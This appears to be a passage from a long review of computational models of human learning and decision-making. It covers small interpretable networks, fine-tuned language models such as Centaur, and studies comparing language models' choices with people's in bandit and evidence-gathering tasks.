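The test gives models with a memory an advantage, because a recurrent network can infer during a block whether a person learns quickly or slowly, whereas the hand-written learner has to use the same six parameter values for every new person. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between people, which fitting the learner to each person would also capture. But these differences can't explain the preference for rising rewards, because no learning rate between 0 and 1 makes a running average favour the rising option.

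Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reaches a related conclusion with a hand-written model. Across seven datasets with 594 people, a model combining fast working memory with a slower, habit-like process explained learning best, and neither part works like standard reinforcement learning. The tasks differ from the four-option task, so the two studies don't confirm each other's mechanisms, but both are evidence against the Rescorla-Wagner learner as a general account of how people learn from reward.

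### Very small networks for individual participants

Another way to keep a network interpretable is to make it tiny. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted networks with only one to four units to individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. Each unit is a single number that the network updates after every trial, much as the Rescorla-Wagner learner updates its estimate, but with a far more flexible rule. A network with one or two units had about 40 to 80 parameters, while the cognitive models had 2 to 10.

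Because of this difference, the researchers judged all models by nested cross-validation. They split each animal's trials into ten parts, trained on eight, used the ninth to choose the settings and tested on the tenth, rotating the parts until each had served as the test. On the animal data, the best networks predicted choices better than all of the more than 30 cognitive models tested, including ideal Bayesian observers. Networks with two units were enough for monkeys in a task where the better option sometimes switched, and networks with four were enough for mice in a more complicated task. When fitted to simulated reinforcement learners and Bayesian agents, the networks predicted as well as the true model but no better, so their flexibility had not led to overfitting.

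When a network has only one unit, a graph can show its whole strategy. The horizontal axis is the current preference between two options, in log-odds, and the vertical axis is how much that preference changes after an outcome. A Bayesian learner that knows one option is good and the other bad treats a loss on the left option as evidence that the right one is good. A network trained on one monkey's choices instead moved towards indifference after losses, as a simple reinforcement learner does.

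In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices, the value of an unrewarded choice drifted towards the value of the other option, rather than towards zero as in the usual forgetting rule. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a hand-written learner, which then outperformed the version with ordinary forgetting and nearly matched the network. This seems to me the best use of such networks, because it produces a short equation that other researchers can test.

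Networks fitted to one subject at a time needed 500 to 3,000 trials to outperform the cognitive models, so the 300 presses per person in the button task would be too few. To reduce the data needed, the researchers first train a large "teacher" network on all subjects, with a label for each, and then train a small network to match the teacher's choice probabilities for one subject. For mice in the most complicated task, this reduced the requirement from 3,000 trials to 350. As in hierarchical fitting, each individual's estimate then draws on the group's data.

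Ji-An and colleagues used this approach for three human tasks with roughly 900 to 2,000 participants each. The best networks had 5 to 20 units, too many to draw in a simple graph, so they summarised these networks with regressions. Networks with two to four units still outperformed cognitive models that track the same number of quantities. They acknowledge that some improvements were numerically modest.

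### Agents with a few internal states

Nicoletti and Celani (2026), in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, infer agents that are always in one of a small number of discrete states, whereas neural networks have continuous internal states. Each state m has a policy π(a | m), which gives the probability of each action a. After the agent acts and observes y, an update rule g(m′ | m, a, y) gives the probability of moving to each state m′.

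Win-stay-lose-shift is such an agent with two states, "press left" and "press right". It stays in its current state after a win and switches to the other after a loss. The Bayesian learner in the button task needs many more states because it tracks how far the evidence for one button is ahead of the evidence for the other, and this lead can take 59 values in a block of 30 trials. An agent that counts the lead only up to three in either direction needs seven states and would often make the same choices as the Bayesian learner.

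The states are hidden, so the likelihood adds up every sequence of states the agent could have gone through:

P(actions | observations) = Σ ρ(m₀) Πₜ π(aₜ | mₜ) g(mₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ, yₜ),

where ρ gives the probability of each starting state. The formula takes the observations as given, so the researcher doesn't need a model of the environment. To find the best agent, Nicoletti and Celani start many candidates with random parameters and let them move through the space of possible agents, influenced by one another's success. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of states, which limits how many states a dataset can support.

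One test of the method used a simulated agent that keeps a running total of the digits it sees and picks action A if the total is even and B if it is odd. From 50 sequences of 100 steps, the method found an agent with three states that reproduces the behaviour exactly. It has one state for the random first choice, one for "even" and one for "odd". The inferred agent predicts choices perfectly but is wrong as an account of the process, since the original agent adds up digits and the inferred one never does. No amount of choice data could have revealed the running total, because both agents produce the same behaviour.

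Nicoletti and Celani also applied the method to rats accumulating evidence and to mice in a task where the better option changed. In both cases, agents with very few states reproduced the behaviour with high accuracy. Some of the inferred agents matched known models, such as evidence counting in which older evidence gradually loses weight, much as it does in a learner with a constant learning rate.

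### Programs and equations found by search

Other researchers search directly for the agent's code. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such systems. In CogFunSearch, a language model repeatedly alters short programs, and the system keeps those that make the observed behaviour more probable. GeCCo gives a language model a description of the task and has it write candidate cognitive models. The paper's method adds evaluation steps that human modellers usually carry out, because a program can fit the data well and still make no psychological sense.

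*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) contrasts GeCCo with SPICE. GeCCo uses a language model, which can propose almost any program but is biased towards ideas in its training data. SPICE first trains neural networks to predict people's behaviour, then searches for a short equation that describes what the networks do. The equation search follows the behavioural data more closely, but can only find equations of certain forms. Automated search also makes non-identifiability worse, because it can produce many different programs that predict the same behaviour.

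The difference in fit between a flexible model and a hand-written one can guide the search for cognitive mechanisms. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the parts of the two-step planning task where a language-model simulator fits people better than the standard cognitive model. One AI agent then proposes mechanisms that might explain the difference, and another turns them into an executable model. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trains a language model to explain people's risky choices in words as well as predict them.

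According to Oh and Gobet, GeCCo's programs predicted choices at least as well as both the best hand-written models and Centaur, a large language model fine-tuned on human choices. If this result holds more widely, researchers will not have to give up readable models to get good predictions.

### Centaur

The methods above train a new model for each task. In 2025, a team led by Marcel Binz at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, published a *Nature* paper on one model for many tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a dataset they had compiled from 160 psychological experiments. The dataset contains over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people, on topics from reward learning to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

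Each record in Psych-101 is a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions, stimuli, responses and any feedback. Training counts only errors in predicting the person's responses, so it does not teach the model to predict the wording of the instructions. Fine-tuning left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones.

They scored Centaur by its average negative log-likelihood per choice for people left out of the training data. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur predicted these people's choices better than cognitive models written for the particular experiments. It also did well when the team changed the story of the two-step task from the spaceships used in Psych-101 to magic carpets. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, give the scores on this new version as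 0.51 for Centaur, 0.61 for the cognitive model and 0.63 for Llama without fine-tuning. The models therefore gave the choices people made typical probabilities of about 60%, 54% and 53%. Over 300 decisions, Centaur's lead over the cognitive model is 30 log units.

That is a large difference, but the cognitive model, which combines planning with simple reward learning, had a disadvantage. The team estimated its five parameters from people who had played the spaceship version and used the same values for everyone in the new one, whereas Centaur's input included a transcript of each person's earlier choices. The result therefore doesn't show that Centaur would beat the same cognitive model fitted to each person separately, which is how Ostwald and colleagues fit their learners.

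Other results suggest that Centaur resembles people. When it simulated players in the two-step task, they ranged from those who planned ahead to those who merely repeated rewarded choices, in proportions much like those of real participants. In a statistical model, its uncertainty about each choice explained 87% of the variance in response times, compared with 77% for the cognitive models. After fine-tuning, its internal activity was also better at predicting brain activity measured with fMRI.

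### Whether prediction amounts to a theory

Centaur's makers regard a model that can predict and simulate behaviour in all domains as a crucial step towards a unified theory of cognition. Orr and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Even Wrong* that the 2024 preprint presented Centaur itself as the first true unified model of human cognition, a claim the published paper tempered. They argue that the approach leads away from unified theories and towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition".

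Oh and Gobet fine-tuned models of this kind themselves and still agree that they are not theories, because they specify no mechanism that explains how a person arrives at a choice. This objection is sound. Researchers can interpret a fitted learning rate of 0.1 as a claim about how a person weighs recent outcomes, even if the claim is wrong. They can't interpret Centaur's parameters in a comparable way unless someone works out what those parameters do. Researchers might find a mechanism inside such a model, as Ji-An and colleagues did with their tiny networks, but this is much harder with 70 billion parameters.

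Another criticism is that Centaur doesn't always behave like a person when it makes its own choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on a task in which people choose between options either once or six times. With six choices, people do better if they explore first and then settle on the better option. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a task-specific model, but when it made its own choices it showed neither the effect of the number of choices nor a human-like rise in good choices over time, even though the task was in its training data. As with the earlier example of an agent that always repeats the last press, a model can look better than it is when it predicts from the person's own history.

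The same evaluation used a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data. Participants have to discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. A task-specific model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur made its own choices, it was less accurate than people and more likely to keep using an outdated rule and to abandon a correct one.

Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior* that Binz responded to the question of reliability when the paper came out. He said that other researchers needed to validate the model and that this was "probably the worst version of Centaur that we will ever have". The team made the model freely available so that others could validate it.

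### What happens when the prompt changes

If Centaur understands an experiment, its predictions should depend on what the participant saw and was told. In 2025, two groups of critics (Xie and Zhu; Liu and Ding) each tested this by removing parts of the transcripts from four experiments. Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the instructions or, in some experiments, everything except the participant's earlier choices. It might therefore be relying on simple regularities, such as people's tendency to repeat their choices.

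Oh and Gobet repeated such tests on a larger scale, with eight smaller models that they had fine-tuned on Psych-101 and 27 experiments. They measured how much of the original information remained:

R = (ln k − score after the change) / (ln k − original score),

where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing. With two options, a model whose score worsens from 0.50 to 0.53 keeps 84% of its information.

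| Content of the transcript | Average R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and feedback replaced by phrases such as "some points" | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices, with a minimal list of the possible actions | −0.26 |

The models clearly use the content of the stimuli and feedback, since without it they do worse than guessing. Earlier choices alone were enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average. However, all the models were trained on complete transcripts, so the altered ones differed from their training data. A score below chance shows that the altered transcripts misled the models, but a model trained only on choices might do better than chance. The test therefore shows what these models rely on, but it does not measure how well earlier choices alone could predict later ones.

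The small effect of deleting the instructions supports part of the criticism. A new participant needs the instructions, but a model trained on thousands of transcripts of the same experiment can identify it without them. People would often behave differently if given different instructions for the same stimuli, and good predictions under the original instructions don't show that the model's predictions would change in the same way.

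In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. This hardly affected the models' predictions in the first, where people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, so the order should not matter. It did affect predictions in the second, where people chose between smaller amounts of money now and larger ones later. Order should matter there because each offer depended on the previous answer.

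### How far the benchmark extends

Oh and Gobet trained 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. Model size made little difference to predictions for new participants in familiar experiments. After fine-tuning, the eight models they mainly compared scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and their own reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524. With enough added parameters, even a model of 0.6 billion parameters matched the reproduction. The similar scores of such different models suggest that they were close to the noise ceiling for these experiments. They had not quite reached it, because doubling the training data still improved the largest model's score by 0.008, though this was less than the gain from each earlier doubling.

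The results differed for 18 new experiments, where the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 and larger models did much better. Only 3 of the 14 models beat a 14-billion-parameter model that had no training on human choices. A psychologist can therefore use one of these models to see how much a theory misses in an experiment like those in Psych-101, but not yet in a new kind of experiment.

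Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. It predicted human behaviour moderately better than the original Llama, with an average effect size of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This result is compatible with Oh and Gobet's because Centaur is much larger than their models and the two studies used different comparisons.

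### The two-step task and brain activity

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that Centaur's results are not special. They gave five general-purpose language models a file describing the two-step task and asked each one to choose 150 times for each of 300 human decisions. They took the share of answers that matched the person's choice as the model's probability for that choice. The best model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored about 0.54 (lower is better) and the worst 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the cognitive model. They conclude that models with no training on Psych-101 can come close to Centaur.

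The comparison doesn't support this conclusion. The file showed which options would pay out on the current trial, which no participant could know before choosing. When the researchers removed this information, the scores of the two models they retested rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.69 that guessing would give. The difference between Maverick and Centaur was not statistically significant (p = 0.095), but the test was approximate and used only 300 decisions, so this is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

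Their brain-activity test has a similar weakness. The language models had to state a predicted activity level for each of 14 brain regions at every decision, and the predictions correlated with the human measurements at 0.86 to 0.93. But the instructions included an example list of activity levels. If some regions are always more active than others during the task, a model could copy the example every time and get a high correlation without predicting any change from one decision to the next. The Centaur team's highest correlation, about 0.37, came from a harder test that used the model's internal activity to predict the signal in each region. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are not comparable and that the example may explain part of the agreement.

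Their conceptual argument is stronger. A language model and a brain that process the same task must both represent its stimuli, choices and rewards, so some correlation between them is likely even if they work quite differently. Model-based fMRI has the same difficulty, since learners with quite different learning rates produce nearly the same brain signals. Da Pelo and colleagues also point out that Centaur's advantage over the original Llama in predicting brain activity shrinks in deeper layers. The response-time result is limited too. Centaur's uncertainty is calculated directly from its choice probabilities, so the result shows that people are slower when their choices are hard to predict, but not how long any step in Centaur takes.

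Da Pelo and colleagues also score Centaur on how well its inner workings match those thought to underlie human performance in the task, and its overall score is 0.42 out of 1. It meets one of four requirements, keeping information from the first choice until the outcome. It fails the other three, which are learning step by step from feedback, planning with an explicit model of the task, and having a limited working memory. I am not convinced that it fails to learn step by step from feedback. One reason they give is that Centaur's parameters stay fixed during the task, but so does the learning rate of a Rescorla-Wagner learner. That learner's estimate changes during the task, and Centaur's internal activity also changes as new outcomes enter the transcript.

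### Digital twins and other successors

Several groups have extended Centaur's approach to other data. Oh and Gobet list Be.FM, which draws on the behavioural science literature; Socrates, which uses large social surveys with information about the respondents; and HumanLLM, which uses social media. Binz and colleagues' new dataset, Psych-201, has about 26 million responses from 208,000 people and includes more studies of children and of different cultures. This addresses a weakness of Psych-101, whose participants were mostly educated people from industrialised Western countries.

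Many of these projects aim to predict individuals. A "digital twin" is a model set up to respond as one particular person would, usually by describing that person in the prompt. Binz and colleagues tested how much such descriptions help language models that had not been fine-tuned on human choices. Before each transcript, they inserted a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available.

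The descriptions made practically no difference to prediction, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations depending on the model. They did not help even in developmental studies, where age is known to affect behaviour. Earlier studies had found that descriptions can make a model's answers resemble those of a population, but a model can match the average for 30-year-olds without predicting how any one of them differs from it.

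The transcripts also contained each person's earlier choices, which probably predict behaviour in the task better than age or education does. The finding is therefore that descriptions add nothing beyond those choices. Descriptions might still help predict a person's first few choices, or later ones when the earlier choices are missing. A model could also learn to use them better. Oh and Gobet cite work on Socrates in which training on pairs of answers from different demographic groups predicted individual responses better than ordinary fine-tuning did.

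For a single task, the small networks that Ji-An and colleagues fit to each person are arguably better digital twins, because they learn from what that person did. It is unknown whether such a twin would predict the same person's behaviour in another task. Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows the same people across experiments, so researchers can't use them to find out. There is some reason to doubt it, because among 291 people who did three learning tasks in one session, learning rates in one task were weak predictors of learning rates in another.

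## Testing whether an AI agent decides as people do

A language model can predict people's choices well and still choose differently from them when it makes its own decisions. To find out how it decides, researchers can give it the same task as people and fit the same candidate agent models to both sets of choices. In *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025) object that most evaluations of AI agents measure performance and ignore the process behind it. They propose, among other things, recovering decision strategies from sequences of actions.

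Two agents can get the same score through different processes. In the button task, one agent might fail to press the better button on a fifth of trials because it learns slowly, and another because it learns quickly but often presses the wrong button by mistake.

### How to make the comparison

The AI agent should get the same instructions, payout probabilities and number of trials as the people, and see the outcomes of its own choices. Some differences are hard to avoid, such as people usually seeing coloured buttons while a language model reads text and can name a button that isn't available. Companies update their models, so the researcher should record the exact version, the date, the prompt and the settings.

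The researcher next fits the same candidate models to both groups. The candidates should include random pressing and some models that few psychologists would propose for people, such as one that favours whichever option the prompt lists first. The researcher then repeats the recovery tests at the parameter values fitted to the AI agent, because a method that works for people can fail at those values. If the agent chooses almost at random, little can be learned about its memory from its choices. If it almost never picks the option it values less, its inverse temperature must be high but can't be estimated precisely.

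If recovery is good, the researcher can compare which candidate model performs best in each group, how the parameters are distributed, and on which trials the errors occur. The researcher can also use the model fitted to one group to predict the other group's choices. Suppose the evidence favours one of two buttons by 4 to 1, and people choose it 92% of the time and the AI agent 70%. The people's model gives the AI agent's choices an average log-probability of −0.82, which is worse than guessing (−0.69). The AI agent's model gives people's choices an average of −0.42, which is much better than guessing, though people's own model reaches −0.28. The two results differ because a confident prediction lowers the average sharply when it is wrong. A researcher who only used the AI agent's model to predict people's choices might conclude that the two groups decide in much the same way.

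Finally, the researcher changes the task and checks whether people and the AI agent respond alike. For instance, the better button could start switching sides in the middle of a block. People and an agent with the same learning rate before the change may adjust it differently afterwards.

### Gathering evidence and drawing a conclusion

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) carried out several of these steps in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, with a task that separates gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the button that favours red. Only this answer counts. In each round the program hides up to three buttons at random. When the player's favourite button is hidden, the next press shows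 whether the player was following the evidence or just repeating a choice.

Fifty people played in a live competition, and 46 finished all 100 games. Twenty-eight language models played a text version, with at least 1,400 games per model and setting. The researchers tested eight 2025 models at both low effort and high effort, at which a model reasons at length before it answers: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 mini and GLM-4.5. The other 20, from 2024 and 2025, were Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, a small DeepSeek-R1 model, five Llama models, five Qwen models, two Apertus models, one Gemma model and two versions of Centaur.

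The reference policy follows Bayes' rule. Each red multiplies the odds that a button is the special one by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. In one game that Guiomar and colleagues print in full, button C showed five reds and two greens, A showed three reds and one green, and B and D each showed one red and one green. The probability of being the special button is therefore 44% for A, 29% for C and 14% each for B and D, so A is the best answer even though C showed more reds.

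With these payout probabilities, the best way to gather evidence is to press the most probable button among those visible. The researchers confirmed this by working backwards through all 490,314 possible combinations of results. A player who follows this strategy and then names the most probable button succeeds in 68% of games on average, ranging from 42% in games with two rounds to 83% in games with fifteen.

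Comparing the other players with this optimal player splits their lost success into two parts. Sampling loss is how much less often a perfect reasoner would succeed than the optimal player if it had only the player's own observations. Inference loss is the additional success the player loses by naming the wrong button at the end. The table shows both in percentage points, along with two fitted parameters.

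| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Sampling gain m | Final sharpness κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 1.74 | 1.71 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 | 0.63 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 | 0.60 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 | 0.70 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 7.4 | 22.8 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
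| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | 4.6 | 2.2 | 0.62 | 1.74 |
| Grok 3 mini, low effort | 6.2 | 1.7 | 0.67 | 1.71 |
| Grok 3 mini, high effort | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.68 | 1.94 |

People succeeded in about 61% of games and GPT-5 at high effort in about 60%, but they failed for different reasons. People gathered evidence almost perfectly and lost most of their points at the final answer, while GPT-5 did the opposite. Across the eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from final answers (inference loss) by 10.9 points on average, but the loss from gathering evidence (sampling loss) by only 3.0. Every language model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was statistically significant for all but Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort.

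Extended reasoning therefore brought the models' inference closer to people's, but mainly by improving it. Most of the eight models now make fewer inference errors than people do, whereas before they made more. Without the optimal player for comparison, researchers could easily mistake this improvement for a growing resemblance to people.

### The fitted variables

To describe how each player decides, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model that starts from the Bayesian probabilities and allows several departures from them. Players can forget or cling to early evidence, choose more or less decisively, have favourite buttons, repeat their last press, and try to press hidden buttons. If memory is perfect, the probability of naming button k at the end is

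P(k) ∝ ω_k × p_k^κ,

where p_k is the Bayesian probability, ω_k is the player's preference for that button regardless of evidence, and κ is the sharpness in the table. In the printed game, a player with no favourites names A 44% of the time at κ = 1 and 57% at people's value of 1.71. The optimal player always names A. Presses during sampling follow a similar rule, with an exponent that grows as observations accumulate and reaches m in the last round.

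At high effort, all eight models have a κ between 1.6 and 2.1, close to people's, but their m is between 0.45 and 0.79, less than half of people's 1.74. In the last sampling round, with two buttons visible and odds of 4 to 1, these differences in m imply that people press the more probable button 92% of the time and GPT-5 presses it 70% of the time, leaving aside memory, favourites and repetition. Reasoning for longer may not close this gap, because gpt-oss-20b already wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before each sampling choice, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer.

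The models' memory also moved closer to people's at high effort, but again overshot it. People's fitted memory gives evidence from ten rounds ago about 44% of the weight of new evidence. At high effort, the models weight all evidence almost equally, perhaps because they can reread the whole game in the prompt. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b's fitted memory gives almost no weight to anything after the first observation. That estimate is uncertain because the model's final choices depend too little on the evidence to reveal much about its memory.

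The researchers reran parameter recovery at each player's own fitted values and report that it worked, except for the memory parameter in players who chose nearly at random. Simulated games reproduced the players' inference losses closely (a correlation of 0.95) and their sampling losses less closely (0.75). The model also predicted new choices better than a weak baseline that picks each button with a fixed frequency.

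In the printed game, a stronger rival to Bayes' rule is choosing the button with the highest share of reds. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote that it was comparing these shares, 3 out of 4 for A and 5 out of 7 for C, and it correctly named A. Written reasoning is not always an accurate record of what a model computes, but if it is accurate here, the model reached the Bayesian answer by another rule. The two rules can give different answers. A button with one red and no greens has a higher share of reds than one with eight reds and one green, but Bayes' rule favours the second by 12 to 1. Games with buttons like these could show which rule the model follows.

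The human fit is also limited because it describes all 46 people with one set of parameters, although their success rates ranged from about 37% to 77%. A model with the same κ as people therefore resembles the group as a whole, but may not resemble any individual in it. Neither version of Centaur resembled people here, as both performed near chance despite being trained on human choices.

### Language models in bandit tasks

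Much of the other work uses bandit tasks, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payouts, as in the button task. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used published data from two such tasks. 45 people had played ten-round games with two slot machines, and 31 people had chosen 300 times among four machines whose average payouts drifted. Between March and August 2025, the researchers gave the same tasks to GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

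In their main model, a Kalman filter estimates each machine's payout Q and the uncertainty S of that estimate. The probability of choosing machine k is then proportional to

exp(β [Q_k + φ S_k + ρ × repeat_k]),

where repeat_k is 1 for the machine chosen last and 0 for the others. The parameter φ measures directed exploration, meaning that the player tries a machine because it is uncertain. At φ = 1, one extra point of uncertainty attracts the player as much as one extra point of payout. A lower β means more random choices.

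| Player | β, two machines | φ, two machines | β, four machines | φ, four machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.09 | −7.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | −4.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.11 | −2.93 |
| o3-mini, high thinking | 0.42 | 2.56 | 0.10 | −4.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.59 | 3.61 | 0.14 | −2.46 |
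| UCB algorithm | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.06 | −9.98 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people's β and φ almost exactly in games with two machines once it could think before answering, though its tendency to repeat choices was weaker (0.24, against 1.08 for people). The match also depends on the choice rule. Zhang and colleagues fitted another rule, in which the effect of a payout difference can grow as uncertainty shrinks, and it predicted both people and Gemini slightly better. Under this rule, a one-point difference has a weight of 0.13 for Gemini and 0.23 for people after one try of each machine, and 0.70 and 0.47 after five tries of each. Gemini therefore starts out less decisive than people and ends up more decisive, which the main model can't show because its β stays the same throughout a game.

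With four machines, no language model matched people. All of them had a negative φ, but this is weak evidence that they avoid uncertain machines, because the UCB algorithm (last row of the table) has the most negative φ even though it adds a bonus for uncertainty by design. This is probably because UCB assumes fixed payouts, whereas the fitted Kalman filter accounts for drift and becomes less certain about machines that the player hasn't tried for a while. UCB's estimates give it less reason to go back to those machines, so it appears averse to uncertainty when the model is fitted to its choices. The language models may also have assumed fixed payouts. Their prompt mentioned "uncertain rewards over time" but did not say that the averages would drift, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models committed too early, as if rewards were fixed.

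The recovery test doesn't resolve the question, because it used parameter values typical of people, with φ around 0.9. Performance doesn't resolve it either, because DeepSeek-R1 and people performed similarly even though their φ values differed greatly. DeepSeek-R1 earned 1,532 points less than the best possible choices would have, and people earned 1,509 less.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, fitted a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a softmax rule to choices made by DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, using 200 runs of 100 choices per condition. When both options gave a reward 25% of the time, average learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22. When one gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, they were between 0.17 and 0.33. The inverse temperature was almost always 5, the highest value they allowed. They did not fit the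 model to human choices, so the study can't show whether these parameters are human-like.

The fit is probably also poor in absolute terms. If a reward counts as 1, an option rewarded a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25. With an inverse temperature of 5, the softmax rule predicts that a player will choose it over an option valued at zero about 78% of the time. Yet at the strictest settings, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses. A tendency to repeat choices would explain this better, and leaving that tendency out of the model can make learning rates look lower than they are. Wang and colleagues call the high inverse temperature genuine, but also suggest checking this by adding repetition to the model.

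Zhang and colleagues ran further tests in early 2026, some with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, and again found that thinking increased directed exploration in the two-machine task. The newest models in these three studies still date from 2025, so the results may not hold for more recent ones.

### Prices, ratings and nudges

Tests can also use more realistic choices. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents shop on a website and varied the prices, ratings and psychological nudges. These changes shifted the agents' choices predictably and substantially. The researchers conclude that the agents' choices are strongly biased, even though the agents lack the cognitive limits behind human biases.

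Sensible shoppers consider prices and ratings, so sensitivity to them is not in itself a bias. The response to nudges is more revealing, because a nudge may contain no information about the product. But people also respond to nudges, and a shift in the same direction doesn't show that agents weigh things as people do. A better test would be to fit the same choice model to people and agents who saw the same pages. For example, if a "bestseller" label affected people's choices as much as a $2 discount and agents' choices as much as a $10 discount, the agents would be giving the label much more weight relative to price.

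### Prompts, settings and repeated runs

Wording affects language models in ways that the usual learning models leave out. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that informative labels on the options made models explore less. As a result, the models did better when the labels matched the actual rewards and much worse when the labels didn't. Negative rewards also led to much more exploration than equivalent positive ones. A Rescorla-Wagner learner whose value estimates start at zero would do the same, because an untried option then looks better than one that has just lost points. The researchers attribute the effect to reward expectations that the models acquired in training.

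Researchers testing whether a model behaves like a person can influence the result by prompting it to act like one. Zhang and colleagues told each model, "You are a real human agent". Their results therefore show how the models play when told to act as people, and the same models might explore differently without that sentence.

Published tasks raise a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues used tasks published in 2006 and 2018, so the models' training data may include descriptions of the tasks and of how people behave in them. A model could then reproduce a known result without learning from rewards as people do. A new cover story makes a task harder to recognise, but changing the task's structure is a better test because the published results no longer apply.

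The effects of sampling temperature are easy to mistake for exploration. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token from the probabilities it has computed. If the model answers with a single token, doubling the temperature halves the log-odds between two options, and therefore the fitted β. In Wang and colleagues' study, raising the temperature from 0 to 2, along with a related setting, reduced Gemini 2.5's choices of the better option from 98% to 65%. At the higher settings, the model also switched options after 32% of wins, which is a poor way to look for information. Its rewards fell from 74 to 50. The researchers attribute this to invalid answers, but only about 2% of responses were invalid, too few to explain the fall. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, temperature did not significantly affect the fitted parameters.

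Repeated runs of one model are also not equivalent to a sample of different people. In the two-machine task, φ had a standard deviation of 0.85 across people but only 0.12 across runs of o3-mini with high thinking. Three hundred runs give a precise estimate for one model with one prompt, but adding more runs doesn't show how other models behave. A standard test that treats each run as a person will make even trivial differences between the model and people look significant.

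Averages over runs can also hide differences. When both options paid equally often, people in an earlier study chose each about half the time, and so did DeepSeek on average. But that share varied more between DeepSeek's runs (0.45) than between people (0.18), because most runs settled on one option.

### Reading and altering internal activity

Researchers who have a language model's weights can record all of its internal activity, change part of it and rerun the same trial with the same history, which they cannot do with a human subject. They can therefore test whether the model computes a variable that they have inferred from its choices.

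Suppose a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a learning rate of 0.2 fits a model's choices well. Researchers look for activity inside the model that tracks the learner's prediction error from trial to trial, then increase that activity by the equivalent of a 0.5 rise in prediction error. If the model uses this activity as the learner would, its estimate for the chosen option should be 0.1 higher than without the change, and it should be more likely to choose that option again. A random change of the same size serves as a control, because almost any large disturbance can alter a choice.

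In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 70B, a model trained only to predict the next token, on three reward-learning tasks. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these features closely matched temporal-difference errors, a kind of prediction error that researchers have linked to dopamine. When they altered these features, the model's prediction errors and option values changed too. These results are stronger evidence for a learning mechanism than any fit to choices, because agents with different mechanisms can make identical choices.

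Guiomar and colleagues recorded gpt-oss-20b's internal activity without altering it, and could predict the model's choices well from that activity at both levels of effort. In the printed game, the activity at high effort moved from a pattern typical of choosing C to one typical of choosing A as the evidence changed, and at low effort it stayed near C, as the fitted models predicted. But this pattern comes from a single game. The recordings also cover only the last five tokens of the model's reasoning, when it has often already written down its answer. The researchers acknowledge that the result is a correlation.

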